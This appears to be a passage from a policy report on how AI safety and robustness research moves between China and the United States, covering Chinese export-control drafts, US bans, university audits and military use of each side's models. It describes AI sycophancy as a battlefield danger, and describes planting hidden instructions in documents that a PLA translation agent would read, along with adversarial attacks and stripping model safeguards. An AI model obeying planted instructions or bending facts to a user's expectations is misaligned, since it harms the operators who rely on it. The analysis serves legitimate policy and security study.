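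Translation is no longer the main obstacle. A language model can translate a 20-page paper in a minute or two, well enough for an engineer to follow the method, and many American laboratories have members who read Chinese. An engineer still has to know the paper exists and get a copy.

It has become harder to get documents from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic literature. Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI in June 2022. The following March, the company told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and some official statistics from April 1, though journals stayed available.

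The loss of dissertations probably matters most for safety research. A conference paper has about nine pages for its main argument, while a doctoral dissertation often has well over a hundred, with room for settings, failed attempts and the reasons for each choice. An engineer rebuilding an attack from a paper usually lacks these details. Many students in strong laboratories also publish their main results in English, so the loss is mostly of detail and of work from weaker or more specialised universities.

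American translators concentrate on policy. CSET, for example, translated *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a Chinese reply to American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to CSET's introduction, the document matters because it was the Chinese government's first direct response to the claim that Moonshot had trained the model on the output of American ones. But the ministry's own website appears to carry the same statement in English. The ChinAI newsletter and Concordia AI translate or summarise more technical material, though each can cover only a small part of what is published.

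The US government used to sell subscribers translations of foreign news and other open sources through its World News Connection service, which it closed at the end of 2013. Government analysts still translate such material, but university researchers can't read their translations.

### The rule on software flaws

China's rules on security flaws in "network products", both hardware and software, took effect in September 2021. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product has two days to report it to the industry ministry. The rules encourage outside researchers to tell the maker, and generally forbid them to publish details before a fix is available. They also forbid anyone to release tools made for attacking the flaw, or to disclose unpublished flaws to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

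In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in a vast number of programs. The engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers are expected to do. A month later the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

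The ministry shares some of these reports with other agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, according to a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Chinese intelligence officers can therefore learn of a flaw before most users have a patch.

The rules don't mention AI models, but they clearly cover the software around a model, such as the program that runs it on a server or an agent that carries out its instructions. When Chinese researchers found a flaw in the OpenClaw agent, they could report it to the maintainers abroad because the rules make an exception for a product's maker. On a plain reading, they could not have sent it before publication to CAISI or to a company in Texas that merely uses OpenClaw.

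A jailbreak is harder to classify, because it exploits a weakness in what the model learned, and often no patch exists. A chatbot is arguably a software product, and a prompt that defeats its safeguards arguably exploits a flaw in it. If so, the ban on attack tools might also cover many of the code libraries that Chinese universities post openly. Universities have kept posting them for five years, and the authorities seem to treat attacks on models as research. But researchers have no written assurance of this, and might hesitate to publish an attack that works against a Chinese company's chatbot on millions of users' phones.

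The rules also seem to affect ordinary software less than their text might suggest, since 94% of recent public flaws in Chinese products appear in the American database. That figure excludes flaws that never became public, and it doesn't measure how long the state knew about the others beforehand.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until November 15. It also required exporters to register exports of the technologies in the draft, starting immediately and continuing until a revised catalogue takes effect.

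Registration is required for transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of its owner to a foreign party, and anything else the ministry specifies by notice. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report the recipient, destination country, purpose and price.

For large models, the draft sets three thresholds, and meeting one is enough. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, lists them as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, and capability in the world's top ten. A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

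operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are the ones the model uses for any single token. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is 30 times higher.

Rong counts three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong judges that it meets the ranking test. That test is the strangest of the three, because a developer can't be sure of a model's rank until other people have tried it, and the rank falls whenever a competitor releases a better model.

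Training data can matter regardless of a model's size. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

An AI agent could need an export licence even if it usually fails at long jobs. Rong reports that one way to meet the threshold is to break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, split it correctly 80% of the time and complete 90% of the subtasks. If every subtask has to succeed and failures are independent, such an agent would finish a correctly split 20-subtask job about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

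The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. American red-teamers would like to have both, since defenders use the same tools as attackers. The ministry's spokesperson justified the ban by saying that non-state groups or malicious actors could get such tools and use them to attack critical infrastructure. That worry is reasonable, and Anthropic gives similar reasons for limiting access to its strongest models.

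### Whether a new Kimi K3 could get out

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, so that model should be exempt. Rong reads the draft the same way.

Releasing the weights of a new model of the same size would be an export of restricted technology, because the weights are not public before release and the model is above the parameter threshold. But the ministry's spokesperson said open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which would let exporters go ahead almost as soon as they report. Ordinary applications for restricted technology take longer. Under regulations from 2001, the ministry has 30 working days to make an initial decision, and a second review follows once the parties have signed a contract.

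| What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3 | Exempt |
| A new open release above a threshold | Restricted, with an automatic licence |
| Closed weights above a threshold, installed on a foreign customer's servers | Restricted, with an ordinary licence |
| The same weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Restricted, with an automatic licence possible |
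| Use of a restricted model through a website, app or API | Not covered |
| A model trained on "core data" | Banned |

So a new Kimi K3 would be licensed automatically, unless Moonshot had trained it on core data. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, Moonshot would only have to register. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on October 22 in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and had completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad.

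In Stan's English translation, the two companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like permission. In the Chinese sentence, they completed the formalities and then the releases. A regulator that grants rights can also refuse them, but the announcement describes registration as a way of gathering information. The thresholds are in an attachment to the announcement, in Chinese and in the file format of a Chinese office program, so most foreigners will know them only through reports like these.

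Moonshot would still have some reason to worry about a successor to K3. The spokesperson's promise covers "open source", a term many programmers reserve for licences that let anyone use the software for any purpose, and K3 has a custom licence with commercial restrictions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoids this doubt because it has the permissive MIT licence. Lawyers will presumably ask the ministry whether restricted weights like K3's qualify, and the final catalogue may settle the question.

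The government could also tighten its rules. Reuters reported in July, and repeated in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), that Chinese authorities had discussed with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft is much milder, but the same ministries could make automatic licences harder to get with little warning, so a developer planning a release can't rely on them as it could on a full exemption.

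China's draft export control catalogue would restrict AI technology for finding software flaws, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is among the best models in the world at that task. Its weights are probably already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) appeared six days after the draft. If the weights are out, the final catalogue will come too late to stop their release.

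Most of the safety material Americans have would be far below the thresholds. The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters, 1/250 of the limit. The BeaverTails dataset has been public since 2023. Papers also appear to be unaffected, since publishing one doesn't transfer ownership or license anything, although the spokesperson's list of automatic licences includes open-source releases but not papers. A Chinese group could not get an automatic licence to publish a working AI malware generator as a red-teaming tool, because those licences are for restricted technology and the generator would be banned.

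Yuyuan Tantian also argues for keeping releases open. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so open weights let many more institutions check a model's safety. CAISI's downloads of Chinese weights are an example. Yuyuan Tantian has an obvious interest in making Chinese policy look generous. Its argument is sound but incomplete, because open weights also let criminals remove the safeguards.

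The controls restrict the sale of companies more tightly than the sharing of files. Rong traces part of the draft to Manus, a Chinese start-up whose agent became famous in 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Under the draft, handing control of a company with listed technology to a foreign buyer is an export. Meta can still read anything Manus has published, but it can't acquire the staff and unpublished code behind it.

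US export rules similarly don't generally apply to information that is freely available to the public, or to the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

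### American bans and lists

American restrictions mostly govern who may use Chinese models and who may work with Chinese institutions. The strictest applies to the armed forces. In December 2025 the annual defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

Excluding DeepSeek is simple when it is an app on an officer's phone, but harder when others have built models from DeepSeek's. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result under its own name, though nearly all of the model's knowledge came from DeepSeek. Roblox trained its guard model partly on explanations generated by R1, but the model contains no DeepSeek weights. A strict official might exclude Perplexity's model, but hardly anyone would exclude Roblox's.

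On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that it considers supporters of the Chinese military, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that follows export controls. Starting June 30, 2026, a 2023 law bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies, and a year later it also bars the Pentagon from buying their goods or services through other suppliers. The listing is not itself a sanction, and any American may still download Alibaba's Qwen models.

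The second ban could matter for safety tools, because American suppliers build on Qwen. DynaGuard, a guard model from the University of Maryland and Capital One, started from Qwen3 weights. If a contractor offered the Pentagon a product containing such a guard, the contractor's lawyers would have to decide whether the product includes something Alibaba made. Many would probably advise using Llama or Gemma instead, even if the law allowed Qwen, because switching costs less than a legal dispute.

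Alibaba sued the Defense Department before the end of June, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. China's government retaliated on June 22 by banning exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies and telling its own agencies not to buy products made by 46 others, mostly defence firms. Neither measure applies to publications.

No comparable ban applied to private users in the United States in the summer of 2026, but people in Washington and Silicon Valley were discussing one. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes the debate after K3's release, when Chinese open-weight models were gaining users abroad. The Commerce Department could impose a ban through its power to block transactions in information technology from countries it regards as adversaries. It used that power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian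 company Kaspersky's antivirus software.

A ban on Chinese weights would be much harder to enforce than the ban on Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky had to keep selling and updating its product, but thousands of people already have copies of Qwen that work without Alibaba. A ban could still stop American cloud companies from offering the models, and it would deter large firms from using them. Safety researchers who compare Qwen's matched versions would need an exemption to continue.

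American officials also said they would investigate Chinese companies for distilling American models, which means training other models on their output, and threatened sanctions for theft of intellectual property. The Chinese commerce ministry denied the accusation and objected to what it called the politicisation of technology. The US Commerce Department already restricts exports to Zhipu, now Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both have been on its Entity List since 2025, so American companies need a licence to send them controlled technology. In June 2026, though, the department paused plans to add more than a hundred Chinese companies to the list, according to the Shenzhen bulletin of June 22.

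The Entity List restricts what Americans send to either institution, so they can still read its papers. But the list can discourage exchange. For example, an American university that wanted to help the Beijing Academy improve a safety test would need a lawyer to check whether any unpublished code it sent required a licence.

### Controls on American models

For a few weeks in June 2026, the United States restricted foreign use of some American AI models. The Shenzhen centre reported that the Commerce Department had barred foreign entities from using two models, and its July 6 bulletin said the department had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's core models.

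This order restricted use itself, while China's October draft does not restrict use through an API. Had the order lasted, Chinese testers would have found it harder to include Anthropic's newest models in comparisons such as ForesightSafety Bench, and American buyers would have lost some of the few independent results that cover both countries' models. Company policy already makes such tests difficult. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based.

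### Audits of universities

On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities and research institutions to audit their links with foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American research. The institutions had two weeks to report their findings and any action they had taken, including ending partnerships, or they could lose eligibility for federal research money. According to the Shenzhen bulletin of August 24, the list behind the order names 130 organisations, 88 of them Chinese and the rest Russian and Iranian.

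The Pentagon draws up the list under section 1286 of the 2019 defence law. It may not fund research done with a listed organisation or with that organisation's equipment. The list doesn't forbid contact, but the Pentagon has warned researchers that working with people from these organisations could affect their chances of funding. The 2023 edition included Beihang University, where researchers wrote LlamaFactory, the free training tool that Nvidia used for its guard. A professor would have to report writing a paper with LlamaFactory's makers as a partnership, but not downloading the tool.

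Two weeks is very little time to review every academic and financial link at a large university. Administrators under that pressure have good reason to end doubtful projects rather than study them, including some harmless ones, such as work on making medical image classifiers more robust. The Pentagon has a real problem to solve, since some Chinese universities on the list work closely with the PLA. But the audits will probably reduce joint papers faster than they reduce the PLA's access to American research, most of which is public.

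A White House strategy published the day after the order goes further. It calls for ending basic research funding for high-risk organisations and names the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which now includes Alibaba and Baidu. It also calls for automated security checks on federally funded projects. Federal agencies rarely pay Alibaba for research, so the main effect may be on American academics who write papers with its staff.

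### The dispute at NeurIPS

Some of these lists nearly affected the main route by which Chinese safety research reaches American readers. In March 2026 the handbook for that year's NeurIPS conference stated that the organisers could not provide services such as peer review and publication to institutions under American sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that covers many lists, including the Entity List, so it appeared to exclude researchers from companies such as Huawei.

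The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body that represents scientists, responded by ending its travel funding for the conference and declining to count NeurIPS 2026 papers in its evaluations. The organisers apologised and narrowed the rule, explaining that the search tool covered far more institutions than the law required them to exclude.

China had been the largest contributor to the conference the year before, so NeurIPS would have lost a large share of its papers in a lasting boycott. American readers would have lost less, since most authors also post their papers on public preprint sites. But they would have had to find the Chinese papers without the help of the conference's reviewers, and Chinese researchers would have had less reason to write in English.

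## Military value of Chinese civilian research to the United States

None of these restrictions stops American military engineers from reading Chinese papers or downloading attack code from Chinese universities. They might use such work to test American systems, look for weaknesses in systems the PLA buys, or judge how seriously Chinese engineers take reliability.

### Testing American systems with Chinese methods

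The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that builds software for testing military AI. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes one of its tools, which has a common format that lets it work with JATIC's other software, and an application for people who write little code. HEART is drawn from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which includes Tsinghua's momentum attack, but it has only some of the toolbox's attacks and may not include that one.

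The documentation does lead testers to one attack that came partly from China. IBM's *Patch Attack*, a guide to fooling a model with a patch placed in the scene, mentions the adversarial laser beam as another attack that works on physical objects. Researchers at Alibaba and at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia published the laser attack in 2021. A program searches for a beam colour, angle and width that make a classifier mislabel the object the beam crosses. In 2026 the Pentagon listed Alibaba as a supporter of the Chinese military.

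DARPA's robustness programme, which helped pay for the toolbox, had also passed some of its tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office by 2024, according to NDTV. But none of this shows that a tester has run a Chinese-developed attack on a real military system. IBM's *DoD Tutorial* follows a fictional tester through an evaluation with HEART. Military test results are seldom public, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

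Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, is a clearer case of use. For its 2024 image classifier, the laboratory scaled up a method of training on generated images that Wang and Pang's group in Wuhan and Singapore had published. DeepMind had used generated images earlier, so the group shares the credit. The Livermore work was also basic research on very small images, far from use in a weapon.

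Losing any single Chinese method would probably have little effect on American testers. The Johns Hopkins version of the momentum attack, for example, works better than the Chinese original. Losing all Chinese methods would do more harm, because China leads the world in articles on adversarial machine learning, and a tester who ignored this work would tend to overestimate how well a system resists attack.

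Most of those articles concern ordinary photographs, but armed forces also rely on radar and infrared, and some open research deals with military sensors. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on programs that recognise targets in radar images. These images contain little information compared with photographs, and earlier attacks often had to distort them visibly. The new attack bends the image slightly, with separate limits for the target and its surroundings. It works partly because the programs rely too much on the background. The code is public, so a test office could use it to check whether a program identifies a tank by the tank itself or by the ground around it.

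The result probably overstates the danger in the field, because the attack changes the image file after the radar has produced it. An enemy would have to get the same effect by changing the tank or the ground.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

US forces can learn about an opponent from tests of Chinese models only if the PLA uses those models. The PLA has at least tried to buy them. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published their paper, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, reported seeing a dozen such tenders from 2025 and just one that mentioned Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

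Later studies found requests for more models. The 2025 notices in the table come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown think tank. The others come from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, as summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

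| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, to adapt locally | GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
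| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Software and agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

The two cyber ranges may be the same project, since both notices also list "intelligent penetration" as a requirement. Adding up the projects found by different studies could therefore count some of them twice.

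A tender shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it or may have soon stopped using it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) likewise treats thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of priorities and ambitions. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent". The procurement site they searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so the DeepSeek notices were roughly one in 100,000. That fraction understates the PLA's interest, because armies also buy food, boots and buildings, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear on a public site.

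Use by Chinese weapons designers is better documented. According to Cheung and Lau, a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the team there was using DeepSeek. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines* that Beihang University has filed patents for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions.

The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and they have an interest in showing such ties because their chairmen want to extend federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek.

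Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, thinks unclassified sources can't fully show how ready Chinese systems are for military use. He expects the systems to be most useful for intelligence analysis and planning, because weapons have too little power on board to run large models and move too fast to wait for an answer over a network. If he is right, US forces will mostly face DeepSeek or Qwen indirectly, through the plans and reports that Chinese staff write with them.

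### Whether a published weakness carries over

A published test covers one set of weights, but procurement notices are vague about which weights the buyer wants. DeepSeek's best-known model with 70 billion parameters is a version of Meta's Llama retrained on R1's output. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" therefore probably wanted a modified American model, and a test of the full R1 would reveal little about it. "Qwen-32B" could mean any of several models. The gap between the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how much this choice can matter.

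The buyer may then retrain the model. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judges that the PLA is likely prioritising models it has fine-tuned for intelligence work. Private companies do much of the adapting. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, close to three quarters of the PLA's 338 AI suppliers reported no state ownership. An outsider would have to know what each company had changed.

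Experts disagree about how much of a model survives modification. The House committees' foreword says that models adapted from a Chinese original carry its training and behaviour, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars. Both claims could be true, because refusal can depend on a single direction in the activations, while other behaviours may be spread more widely through the weights. Remler argues that a local copy of DeepSeek keeps its bias towards the Communist Party and its weakness against malicious instructions hidden in text. That is plausible for an unmodified copy, but someone would have to test a copy that a military contractor has retrained.

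Most published safety tests measure refusals, which matter little for military purposes because the PLA wants its models to help its own officers. American forces can't type prompts into a Chinese command system, so they would need a weakness they can trigger from outside, through material the system reads.

Agent hijacking fits that description. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a system to translate documents and extract key information from them, and some of those documents would presumably be foreign. An American agency could hide instructions in a document that it expects the PLA to collect. Disconnecting the network from the internet would not prevent this attack if staff carry the document in. Dario Pasquini and colleagues at George Mason University showed in 2024 that the same method can defend a computer, because text planted in its replies can derail an AI attacker. It worked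 against more than 95% of the automated attacks in their tests.

Defenders may need that technique against criminals before they need it against the PLA. Several large South Korean financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

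Published results on hijacking also go out of date. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, but by July 2026 this was no longer true of the best Chinese model.

A published weakness helps against a PLA system only if the PLA runs the tested version, the weakness survives any retraining, the PLA's own filters miss it, and US forces can get the right input to the machine. If each condition had an independent 50 percent chance of being met, the weakness would help one time in 16. The true odds could be much better for a model that a unit has downloaded and never changed.

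Chinese engineers can also read about the weakness and fix it. PLA researchers already study how to protect their models from outsiders. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes a January 2026 paper from the Army Engineering University that proposes ways to hide what a model's public outputs reveal about its logic.

For these reasons the weights are probably worth more to American intelligence than the Chinese papers about them. An American laboratory can download Qwen, retrain it on military text as a Chinese contractor might, and see which attacks still work, without telling anyone. Remler recommends a classified programme of this kind under the Energy Department. Its testers could still save time by starting with attacks described in Chinese papers, such as the prompt that sent R1 into endless reasoning.

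### What civilian papers show about Chinese weapons testing

Unreliable military AI endangers both sides. If American commanders thought that a Chinese early-warning system often mistook birds for missiles, they would worry about an unintended Chinese attack. The volume of Chinese robustness research appears to be evidence that Chinese engineers test carefully, which might make the commanders worry less.

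Approving a weapon involves questions that a research paper doesn't address. Someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, test the whole system with its sensors and operators, retest it after each update, and have the authority to reject it even when commanders want it quickly. A Tsinghua paper might report that a classifier gets 70% of attacked pictures right, but that wouldn't show whether the PLA would accept 70% or had run the test at all. Many robustness papers also describe new attacks, and skill in attacking models doesn't guarantee careful development.

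Writing from inside the Chinese armed forces is more informative. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes gives unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau also cite defence institutes that complained that tests used too few samples and that they could not reproduce results when the network was under stress. Even supporters of DeepSeek at Chinese aircraft design institutes say its claimed benefits must hold up in military testing.

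In June 2026, the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, warned that sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend facts to suit its user's biases, was a "severe threat" (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). For example, a model might interpret radar data as showing a coming attack because the commander using it already expects one.

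Chinese officers' writing about the problem could reassure American readers, because the officers know about it, or alarm them, because it remains unsolved. The writing doesn't show what happens when a system fails its test. The PLA's use of private suppliers makes civilian research slightly more worth reading, since the engineers who build a company's commercial products may also build the PLA's. Even so, Americans can learn from that research how good a component is, but not how the PLA decides whether to put it into service.

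### American work in Chinese military hands

The PLA's use of American AI is better documented than the Pentagon's use of Chinese methods. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media.

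These cases don't count as de facto sharing, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish those models. Anthropic says it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. But distillation itself is an American idea that was published openly. A 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google made the method famous, and the National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model for drones. The method now helps Chinese drones navigate and support targeting decisions when they lose contact with their operators.

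Open-weight models have also reached the PLA. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Sciences, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Recorded Future thinks the PLA and the Chinese defence industry have very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI for intelligence tools. The National University of Defense Technology's work on the momentum attack also builds on Google's research.

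The evidence would lean this way even if use were equal, because Chinese military academics publish papers about their projects and American test offices rarely do. But the rules also differ. US forces are barred from running DeepSeek. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove it too, along with outside products "developed using DeepSeek", according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Read literally, that phrase could cover even Roblox's guard model. Meta's licence forbids the PLA from using Llama, but Meta has no practical way to stop a unit from running it on an isolated computer. The PLA does set some limits of its own. Many of its notices require domestic technology, and Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information.

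Both armies have equal access to published attacks, defences and training techniques, but the United States has an advantage in studying its opponent's models. Remler cites reports that Claude helped with targeting during the American strikes on Iran in 2026, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Chinese analysts can read Anthropic's safety reports and test the public version of Claude through resellers, but they can't download the model to retrain it or examine its internals. Americans can do all of that with DeepSeek and Qwen. This advantage disappears where US forces use open-weight models. Meta has allowed American defence agencies to use Llama since late 2024, and the PLA can study it just as easily.

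Chinese readers also have more public information about how the United States approves weapons than American readers have about China's process. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and, for many systems, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon's weapons testing office publishes an annual report, and Chinese readers can also see that the defence secretary cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025. They can read HEART's manual too, but they can't learn from it what US testers do with a weapon that fails, just as Americans can't learn this about China from a Tsinghua paper.
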